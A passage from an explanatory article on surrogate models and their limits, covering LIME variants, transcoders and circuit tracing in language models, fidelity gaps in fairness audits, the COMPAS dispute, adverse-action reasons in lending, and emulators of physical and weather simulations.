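| Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
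| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have a typical error of at most 0.5. LIME's typical error is barely below 0.5 at its default width and far above 0.5 at a width of 4.

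Most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling, since LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's on average. In the narrowest neighbourhood, the linear model did as well as the hinged one, presumably because the target is almost linear there. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LIME, because the researchers drew the test points the same way as HF-LIME's and LEMON's training points.

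A better fit doesn't always give a better explanation. HF-LIME produces one number per input by adding up the coefficients of all the pieces that involve that input. This loses the shape that made the fit better, so a user would do better to look at the pieces themselves.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit an ordinary decision tree around the case being explained, convert it into an equivalent small neural network, and train that network to match the target more closely. The conversion turns the tree's sharp thresholds into gradual ones. They report consistently higher fidelity than with LIME's usual surrogates on several benchmark datasets. Someone can still follow a case from the first question to a leaf, but a question with a gradual threshold no longer has a plain yes-or-no answer.

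### Replacing the inside of a language model

Most of these methods use only the target's inputs and outputs. A surrogate can match a language model's outputs while computing them differently, so researchers have also built surrogates for the model's internal steps. A typical language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. The units of an MLP, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things.

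A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. It takes the same input, computes a very large number of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given word, and combines the rest to approximate the MLP's output:

features = σ(W₁ × input)

approximate output = W₂ × features

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training reduces the sum of the output error and a penalty for using many features at once. Because few features are active at a time, people can often work out what each one responds to by reading the passages that activate it. In the cross-layer version, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) credits to Anthropic, a feature computed at one layer can also contribute to the approximate outputs of later layers.

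Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's approximation, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, gives what they call a replacement model.

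Small errors at each layer add up, so the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at each layer:

corrected output = approximate output + (MLP's actual output − approximate output)

The corrected model includes error terms that cancel the transcoder's errors, and it keeps the original's attention patterns fixed. It therefore matches the original exactly on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so an exact match is no evidence of a good explanation. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the result comes from readable features and how much from the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

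The researchers then draw a graph of how the features affect one another and the answer. They gave the small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connected to features for writing that word's first letter, and those features connected to the answer.

A graph like this describes the corrected replacement, so the researchers check it by changing features in the original model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature affects another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a change, the two models responded similarly, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

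Some graphs leave out the most important step. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended and given three options, it chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed that the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention layers. A doctor who wanted to know why a model chose one diagnosis from a list could find the same step missing.

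### How often the replacement gives the same next word

Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, a surrogate that differs from its target on half of the less obvious words can't substitute for it.

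The figure has not clearly improved since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still gives about 50%. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a token accuracy of 59% with 79 active features in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, and describes this as consistent with Anthropic's results.

Agreement is much higher on some other tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Such figures are hard to compare without knowing how predictable the test words are and whether the replacement includes error terms, which force agreement.

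Agreement is also higher when the surrogate has less to explain. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) approximates only the changes that turned an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters into a reasoning model. The ordinary model already agreed with the reasoning model on 61% of tokens, and adding the adapters raised this to between 86% and 91%. The method could suit a team that wants to know what further training changed.

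Another measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that passes only through readable features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports a score of 0.617 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.577 for a standard set of transcoders with the same number of features. Even at the higher score, nearly two-fifths of the influence in these graphs passes through error terms.

### Whether the features belong to the model

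A transcoder's features could reflect its own training more than the language model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this by training pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Google's Gemma 3, changing only the random starting point. Only about 20,000 of the roughly 256,000 features in each transcoder had a close match in the other, and about 22,000 did when each transcoder had a million features.

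More than half of the features that reappeared corresponded to single neurons in the original MLP. In a Llama model, removing the contributions of a group of these features cut accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement directly from the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small learned correction. It matched the model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although transcoders matched the MLP's output more closely. This reverses part of Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoders beat neurons on every measure, and the learned correction seems to be the reason. Transcoders still have some advantages, such as picking out specific two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never do.

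The instability is a serious problem in high-stakes use. A lender could reasonably dispute an auditor's explanation if it depends on a feature that disappears when someone retrains the transcoder. Retraining at least once and keeping only the features that reappear would be a sensible precaution.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's own weights into simple parts that add up to the original, instead of fitting a different kind of model. They then check that the parts a prompt doesn't need can be removed in any combination, including the most damaging ones they can find, without changing the output much. Their method gave a better balance between simplicity and accuracy than transcoders did. So far they have applied it to a model with only 67 million parameters.

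### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An explanation is most valuable when it helps people predict what a model will do in a new situation. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network make such predictions possible. They trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, to close brackets in the right order, as in "([]{})". They then simplified the part of the network that finds the matching open bracket, for example by compressing its internal representations to a few dimensions.

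With only four dimensions, the simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original's accuracy on them.

A different simplification, which let the network use only one earlier bracket at a time, had the opposite effect. It matched the original well on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. It would therefore have made the original look more reliable than it was.

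Networks that predict the next character of computer code showed a similar problem. They were trained on Java, then tested on Java and other programming languages with one attention component simplified at a time. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one component reduced agreement with the original network to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no such difference, so not every unfamiliar input causes this problem.

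They suggest that simplification keeps the strongest patterns in a network and loses weaker ones that matter mainly for new inputs. The compressed version of the bracket network tracked whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions. Fitting the surrogate on more varied inputs might help, but a rare pattern could still be too weak to be preserved. These networks had only two or four layers, so it is unclear how large the effect is in commercial models.

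Evidence from larger models is similar. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software, disguising the request with scrambled words and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request. They suspect the prompt differed too much from the transcoder's training data. A safety team would particularly want an explanation for a prompt like this.

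Retraining a surrogate on new inputs can improve its predictions but make its explanations worse. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests transcoders for GPT-2 on newer web pages, company filings and a benchmark of false answers. On that benchmark, further training cut the transcoder's effect on the model's prediction error from 0.047 to 0.011, but a score for whether the features marked as important influence the output fell from 0.735 to 0.579. The paper's method, which adjusts the transcoder without further training, did better on both measures for GPT-2. A team that updates a surrogate therefore has to retest its explanations, even if its predictions have improved.

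## How explanatory surrogates mislead in medicine, courts and lending

Most of the evidence that explanatory surrogates can mislead people comes from tests on public records of patients, defendants and borrowers, not from their use in hospitals, courts or banks. The evidence is clearer about how the explanations go wrong than about how many people they have harmed.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

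A surrogate can match its target model well on average but badly for one group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such fidelity gaps in four public datasets, used to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000, whether a law student passes the bar exam, whether a patient dies in intensive care, and whether a defendant reoffends. For each task they trained two target models, a neural network and a logistic regression, and explained both with LIME, SHAP, a surrogate tree and an additive surrogate.

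They measured the gap in two ways:

gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity

gap between groups = average difference in fidelity across all pairs of groups

Suppose a surrogate matches a hospital's risk model for 96% of men and 86% of women, and half the patients are women. Its overall fidelity is 91%, so fidelity for women is 5 points below the average and 10 points below fidelity for men.

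The headline results are fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. Some detailed results are larger. The table shows the gaps in agreement between LIME and the neural networks, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups | Gap from average | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
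| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The small gaps in the intensive care results offer weak reassurance, because simple agreement is easy to achieve when most patients survive. Balagopalan and colleagues also measured fidelity by AUC, and found a gap of 8.1 points between men and women for a surrogate tree explaining the logistic regression. The logistic regression's own performance differed by only 3.6 points between the two groups.

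The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. In the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the two groups, but the lower-fidelity group was only 6.9 points below average. That group must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means it was the men.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, but only because its arithmetic forces it to match the model's output in every case. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

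### How a surrogate can make a model look fairer

Auditors often check a model's fairness by comparing how frequently it flags each group. If they use a surrogate's flags instead of the target's, the comparison can be badly off. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

surrogate's difference between groups − target's difference between groups = average error for group A − average error for group B

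Here the error is the surrogate's output minus the target's, so it can be negative. The surrogate's output therefore equals the target's output plus the error. Averaging both sides within each group, then subtracting one group's averages from the other's, gives the formula.

Suppose the target model flags 30% of group A and 10% of group B, while the surrogate flags 22% and 14%. The surrogate understates group A's rate by 8 points and overstates group B's by 4, so a true gap of 20 points looks like a gap of 8.

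A surrogate can hide a difference in flag rates between two groups even when its fidelity is the same for both. Suppose that 9% of group A are flagged by the target but not the surrogate, and 1% by the surrogate but not the target. In group B, the figures are 3% and 7%. The surrogate disagrees with the target on 10% of each group, so the fidelity gap is zero. But its flag rate is 8 points too low for group A and 4 points too high for group B, which hides 12 points of the difference. An auditor should therefore check the direction of the errors in each group as well as their number, and should take the flag rates from the target itself whenever possible.

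An operator can also deliberately build a model whose surrogate hides discrimination, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps by retraining the surrogates. For LIME, they fitted each linear model once, found the examples it got wrong, and fitted it again with extra weight on those examples. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points often remained. For surrogate trees, they repeated examples from smaller groups until every group was the same size. This helped in a few cases, such as the neural network for intensive care, but widened the gap considerably for the logistic regression on the same patients.

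They also tried making the target fairer. On the bar exam data, this cut the surrogate tree's gap in simple agreement from 7.4 to 0.8 points, so a team that tracked only agreement could have concluded that the problem was solved. But the gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

Part of the cause may lie in the data. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, created artificial populations in which they could change one thing at a time. LIME's gaps grew in three situations:

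- The target's training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range, such as everyone below a certain level on one input.
- The link between the inputs and the outcome differed between the groups.
- The target lacked an input that affected the outcome.

The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear targets, and the last two also appeared in real income data. If a hospital's model was trained on data from few older women, refitting the surrogate won't add the missing data.

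*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation quality between groups across 162 combinations of dataset, target, explanation method and quality measure. The datasets included German credit records and COMPAS data. Explanation quality differed significantly between groups in 30 combinations (18.5%), while chance alone would produce about eight.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found a much higher share for language models, with explanations of male and female texts differing significantly in quality in 72.4% of 5,040 test runs. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary uses, because in two of the four datasets the model's task was to identify gender. On COMPAS records rewritten as text, 63% of runs showed a significant gap on two standard measures of faithfulness, compared with fewer than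 40% on two newer ones. All five models were small (at most about 355 million parameters), and the largest tended to have fewer gaps on the COMPAS records.

### Reasons that change from one run to the next

LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, so explaining the same case twice can give different reasons. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on census records to predict high income, then explained its output for the same 120 people several times. LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's. The two methods had different sampling budgets, so the comparison may not hold for other settings.

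Patel also tested a routine change to the data, replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. Depending on the bands, this changed the forest's decision for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, the decision stayed the same while SHAP's figure for age changed by more than it normally would when SHAP is re-run.

The order of the reasons was much steadier. The three most important inputs typically stayed the same, so a letter that listed only the main reasons would usually have stayed the same too, while one that said how much each reason counted would not. In four of the six versions, LIME's figure for age moved no more than it did between ordinary runs, but its random variation was large enough to hide a real change, so this is weak evidence that LIME is less sensitive.

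More samples reduce this variation but require more queries to the target. Fixing the random seed also makes the output repeatable, but that output still comes from one arbitrary draw. Better surrogates may help too. Shrestha and colleagues report that HF-LIME's error also varies less than LIME's, including on diabetes records. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a patient would get the same reasons twice.

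### Methods that disagree with each other

Taking more samples doesn't make different explanation methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) ran six methods until their results settled, or with far more samples than usual, and still found widespread disagreement.

They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal for which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. From the interviews, the researchers developed several measures, including

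feature agreement = share of the top k inputs that both explanations include

rank agreement = share of the top k inputs that both explanations put in the same position

Suppose LIME's top three reasons for a defendant's high risk score, in order, are prior offences, age and time in jail, while SHAP's are age, prior offences and sex. Feature agreement is two-thirds because the lists share two of their three features, but rank agreement is zero because neither shared feature has the same rank in both. A third measure, sign agreement, counts a shared feature only if both methods agree on whether it raised or lowered the score.

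For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has 20 inputs instead of seven. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

More recent lending studies find a similar pattern. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that LIME and SHAP shared six of their ten most important inputs on the German credit data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found that the two methods shared eight of ten on 32,581 loan applications. But only one input was in both methods' top three, and home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Neither study used clinical records, but a hospital that ran both methods on one patient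 could also have to choose between two lists.

Some disagreement is legitimate, because LIME and SHAP measure different things, but specialists have no settled way to choose between methods. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, of the 14 people who said they encountered disagreement at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve it. When participants chose between conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition favours plausible explanations over true ones, and people who do so would tend to discard an explanation that reveals a strange fault in the model.

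The remaining two of those 14 people suggested choosing by a measure of fidelity, but these measures can also conflict, which limits their help. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One tests whether the listed inputs are enough to produce the output, and another tests whether the output changes without them. If either of two old defaults would be enough for a refusal, an explanation that lists only one of them does perfectly on the first test but fails the second, because the other default still leads to a refusal.

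*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different remedy, training the target model so that explanation methods agree about it. This could make the model easier to explain, but it requires control over the model, so an outside auditor can't use it. Explanation methods can also agree with each other and still be wrong.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over whether a surrogate relies on the same factors as its target concerns COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The score's owner keeps the formula secret.

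In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS risk scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to the scores and found that, after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later offences, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score.

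Rudin objected to treating this regression, a surrogate, as if it were COMPAS itself. COMPAS might depend on age and criminal history in a more complicated way than the regression allowed, and the regression's race variable might then have accounted for what the other variables missed.

A surrogate can attribute a difference in scores to group membership even when the score doesn't use it. Suppose a score depends only on exact age, giving 8 points at age 26 and 4 points at 44, while the surrogate uses group membership and puts everyone from 25 to 45 in one age band. If three-quarters of group A are 26 and the rest are 44, and the proportions in group B are reversed, the average scores are 7 and 5. The best-fitting surrogate therefore adds 2 points for belonging to group A. If everyone in group A were 26 and everyone in group B were 44, the surrogate would match every score but still attribute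 the difference to group membership instead of age.

ProPublica can answer part of this criticism well, because it calculated the difference in error rates directly from the scores and later arrests, without the regression. It also acknowledged that the COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, and it released its data, which let others check its work. A person wrongly rated high-risk suffers the same harm whether the formula used race or something correlated with it.

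The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides' figures can be right. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that several common standards of fairness can't all be met at once when groups have different underlying rates of reoffending. Rudin's objection weakens the claim that COMPAS itself relies on race, but it doesn't change the fact that its error rates were unequal.

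Researchers have kept explaining models that imitate COMPAS because they can't query COMPAS itself. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) trained boosted trees on ProPublica's data to imitate the COMPAS ratings, then used SHAP on the trees to look for racial discrimination. The trees had an AUC of 0.83, so they put about one in six pairs of defendants with different ratings in the wrong order. The SHAP results describe the trees, and apply to COMPAS only to the extent that both models produce their ratings in the same way.

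In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained two interpretable models of the same kind on the same inputs, one to reproduce COMPAS scores and the other to predict who reoffended. An auditor can compare the two models input by input. If the first gives youth much more weight than the second does, COMPAS may be treating young people as riskier than their reoffending rate justifies. Because both models have the same form, a limitation such as coarse age bands should affect them in similar ways, so a difference between them is better evidence about COMPAS than either model alone. The method also doesn't require querying COMPAS.

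It can't make up for missing data, however. Tan and colleagues also devised a statistical test for missing inputs, which indicated that ProPublica's dataset probably lacked at least one input that COMPAS uses. This is plausible, since COMPAS has more than 130 inputs. If a missing input correlates with race, any surrogate fitted to the public data may show a false effect of race. Someone with access to the formula could quickly check whether COMPAS uses race, but no surrogate fitted from outside can settle the question.

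### The reasons a refused borrower receives

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the rules don't clearly define a principal reason. When the credit model is complex, the reasons an applicant is given therefore depend partly on which explanation method is used.

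*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed one such method. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show how this can leave out the most useful reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently.

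| Factor | Share under the Shapley method | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

The method splits the joint penalty evenly, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and credit enquiries. But the applicant would benefit more from paying down her cards than from fixing either. If the lender's figure for her credit use is wrong because of a clerical error, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

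Ranking the factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in others. Suppose the 4-point penalty applies when either fault is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so both faults would score zero and neither would appear in the notice. A lender could report each such pair as a single reason, but with 20 factors it would have to find the pairs that matter among 190 possible ones.

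The reference profile also affects which factor appears to be the main reason for a denial. Suppose a risk score rises by 1 point for every $10,000 of income below the reference and by 1.5 points for each late payment. An applicant earns $40,000 and has paid late twice. If the reference is someone who only just qualified, earning $45,000 with no late payments, her income adds 0.5 points and her late payments add 3. If the reference is a very strong applicant earning $90,000, her income adds 5 points and becomes the main reason. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, since the applicant wants to know why she fell short of it. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile.

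A list of reasons can describe the model correctly and still mislead the borrower. In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, the model's second most important input was the loan grade, which the lender had already worked out partly from the applicant's credit history. Past defaults ranked sixteenth out of 17. An explanation based on these rankings would probably leave out past defaults, even though they had helped to determine the grade. Because the surrogate explains only the last step of the decision, the lender can avoid this only by tracing the grade back to the data used to calculate it.

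### When a language model writes the explanation

Some lenders and researchers now want a language model to rewrite the list of contributions in ordinary sentences, but this adds another step where errors can occur. Pratama and Tseng examined one rationale written by phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default.

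The size of the loan had the largest effect, about three times that of the next factor, but the rationale left it out. The rationale also said that the applicant's age, income and business purpose had raised the risk, when all three had slightly lowered it. Pratama and Tseng suspect that phi-2 ignored the figures and relied on general assumptions about credit. That could explain the claim about business purpose, but hardly the one about income, since most people would expect a good income to lower the risk.

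This is a single case from a weak model, so it can't establish a failure rate. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter written by a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The letter gave the correct direction and order for every factor it mentioned. It told the applicant that the length of the loan was the main problem and suggested a period closer to 18 months. Even a letter that reports the SHAP values perfectly could still leave out a joint penalty or a past default, because the SHAP values themselves may not show it.

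Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks before anyone sees the text. These would confirm that every factor in the text was on the original list, that each has the right direction, and that the most important one appears. If a check failed, the lender would send a standard template instead. The checks would have caught all the errors in their example, and they cost very little.

Applicants also need to know how far they can rely on the advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card that briefly states the advice's limits. In the paper's example, which uses old German credit records, a bank refuses an applicant who has no savings and suggests that she save 100 marks. The card adds that this advice holds only if she doesn't also open a current account, which could change the decision again. The credit model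 is a decision tree, so the bank can read such limits from its branches. For a large network, the bank would have to search for them by querying the model, and it could miss some.

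## Emulating physical simulations

A single run of a climate model can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, while a credit model can score an applicant in well under a second. So an engineer who wants to emulate a slow simulation may have only a few dozen runs to learn from. But she can choose which inputs to run, including conditions too dangerous to try with a real aircraft.

### Building an emulator

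Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, set out a workflow and apply it to the design of a hybrid-electric aircraft and a simulation of segregation in a city. The core steps are much the same for most emulators:

1. Choose the inputs and their ranges. The ranges should cover every condition the emulator will meet in use, but leave out extremes that are mathematically possible and physically absurd.
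2. Pick the runs. A common method, the Latin hypercube, divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. Ten runs then cover ten levels of every input, whereas a full grid with ten levels of six inputs would take a million.
3. Run the simulation and fit the emulator to the results.
4. Compare the emulator with the simulation on runs held out of the fitting.
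5. Add runs where the emulator is least certain, refit it, and repeat until the held-out errors are small enough or the budget runs out.

If the simulation has random elements, the team should also run it several times on the same input, for some inputs. Otherwise the team can't tell the simulation's noise from the emulator's mistakes.

The fourth step should test the emulator's stated uncertainty as well as its predictions. Saves and colleagues use a measure based on

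ratio = average of (error² / variance stated by the emulator)

A ratio near 1 means the errors are about as large as the emulator predicts. If they are typically twice as large, the ratio is 4. The published measure takes the logarithm and drops the sign, so ratios of 4 and ¼ get the same score. In high-stakes use, the ratio itself is more useful because it shows whether the emulator is overconfident, which is usually more dangerous than being underconfident.

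### Gaussian process emulators

A Gaussian process emulator assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. Its prediction for a new input combines the outputs of the completed runs, and the nearby runs usually count most. It also gives a variance, which is larger where runs are scarce:

mean = μ + cᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)

variance = σ² × (1 − cᵀ C⁻¹ c)

Here y is the list of outputs from the completed runs, μ is the output expected before any runs, and σ is how much outputs typically differ from μ. The list c contains the correlation between the new input and each run, and the table C contains the correlations between the runs themselves. A common formula for the correlation between two inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Software usually estimates μ, σ and ℓ from the runs.

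Suppose a river simulation predicts the peak water level from a day's rainfall. Two runs gave 1 m for 40 mm of rain and 3 m for 80 mm. With μ = 2 m, σ = 1 m and ℓ = 40 mm, the correlation between the two runs is exp(−0.5), or 0.6065. A new input of 60 mm lies halfway between them and has a correlation of 0.8825 with each. The two outputs have equal weight and are 1 m below and 1 m above μ, so the predicted mean is 2 m. Because the two correlations are equal, the variance simplifies to 1 − 2 × 0.8825² / (1 + 0.6065), or 0.03, giving a standard deviation of 0.17 m.

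| Rainfall | Predicted level | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 mm | 2.0 m | 0.17 m |
| 80 mm | 3.0 m | 0 |
| 100 mm | 3.4 m | 0.39 m |
| 120 mm | 3.2 m | 0.74 m |
| 200 mm | 2.0 m | 1.00 m |

The emulator predicts a lower river after 200 mm of rain than after 80 mm. No simulation run is close enough to 200 mm to influence the prediction, so it returns to the prior mean, μ. The standard deviation also grows, but only to its prior value, σ, and the usual 95% range runs from about 0 to 4 m. A 6 m flood would fall well outside that range. The large standard deviation is still a useful signal to run the simulation itself for that case.

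Engineers often replace μ with a trend, such as a straight line, which would stop the predicted level from falling. The extrapolation is then only as good as the trend. For example, Barton's straight line for queues predicted negative waiting times.

Once the software has set σ and ℓ, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the runs are, because the outputs y don't appear in the variance formula. Suppose a floodgate opens automatically at 55 mm of rain and the water level suddenly drops. Neither run would show the drop, and the emulator would still give a standard deviation of 17 cm at 60 mm. Held-out runs can expose this kind of error only if one of them falls where the error occurs.

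### Neural emulators

The time to invert C grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes the inversion take about eight times as long. Neural networks work better for very large sets of runs and for outputs such as whole weather maps. They can also replace things other than simulations, such as a large table of collision-avoidance instructions for aircraft.

Many neural emulators of the atmosphere predict the next state from the current one, then use that prediction as the next input, so small errors can build up. *ArchesClimate* (2025) describes an emulator that predicts each month of a French climate model's output from the previous two months. Its simulations stay stable and physically consistent for up to ten years, and for several important variables they are interchangeable with the climate model's own. This is good fidelity over a decade, but the result doesn't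 cover the century-long projections that many planners need.

An ordinary neural network gives a prediction with no error estimate. A team can train several networks from different random initial weights and use their disagreement as a rough guide to the error, though networks trained on the same simulation runs may all be wrong in the same way. A generative emulator like ArchesClimate can produce many possible futures from the same initial state, and their spread estimates how much the outcome could vary. Either spread may be too narrow on unfamiliar inputs.

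### Explaining a simulation through its emulator

Engineers also want to know which inputs drive a simulation's output. Explaining one case with SHAP can require thousands of evaluations, usually far too many to run on the simulation, so engineers apply SHAP to the emulator instead.

SHAP and similar methods mix values from different cases, so they can give an emulator physically impossible inputs. Suppose the inputs include an aircraft's wingspan and the weight of its wings. SHAP might combine the 60-metre wingspan of one design with the wing weight of a design that spans 20 metres. Nobody could build that wing, and the simulation might find no solution for it, but the emulator still returns a number, which goes into the explanation. Saves and colleagues warn that the explanation can then describe the emulator's extrapolation errors instead of the physics.

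The risk is smaller if the team varied every input independently when choosing the training runs and the simulation could handle all the combinations, because the mixed cases then resemble those runs. The risk is greatest for tightly coupled systems, where one input limits what another can be. Treating wingspan and wing weight as a single input would avoid the impossible wing but make the explanation less detailed.

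Equally accurate emulators can also rank the inputs differently by importance. Saves and colleagues compare the SHAP rankings from several types of emulator and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the emulators learned from the same simulation runs. A more direct check is to change the top-ranked input in the simulation itself and see whether the output changes as expected.

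### Weather models and broken records

The neural networks that now forecast the weather are only partly surrogates. Most learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining a physics model with observations. This is a bit like training a student model on both a teacher's outputs and the true labels, so the networks can forecast better than a physics model. Comparisons between the two measure forecast accuracy, not how closely the network reproduces the physics model.

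Record-breaking heatwaves and storms are a hard test for these networks, because the training data contains nothing as extreme for that place and time of year. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which the weather over land, excluding Antarctica, broke the 1979 to 2017 ERA5 record for that location and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for many records.

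One study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. At most forecast lengths, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on ordinary temperatures, and all three AI models beat it on ordinary wind speeds. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all forecast lengths, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Results for 2018 were similar.

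Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a forecast is right. Zhang advises against relying on AI alone in high-risk uses and recommends running both AI and physics-based models in a press release from his university, KIT, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

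### Why an average forecast misses extremes

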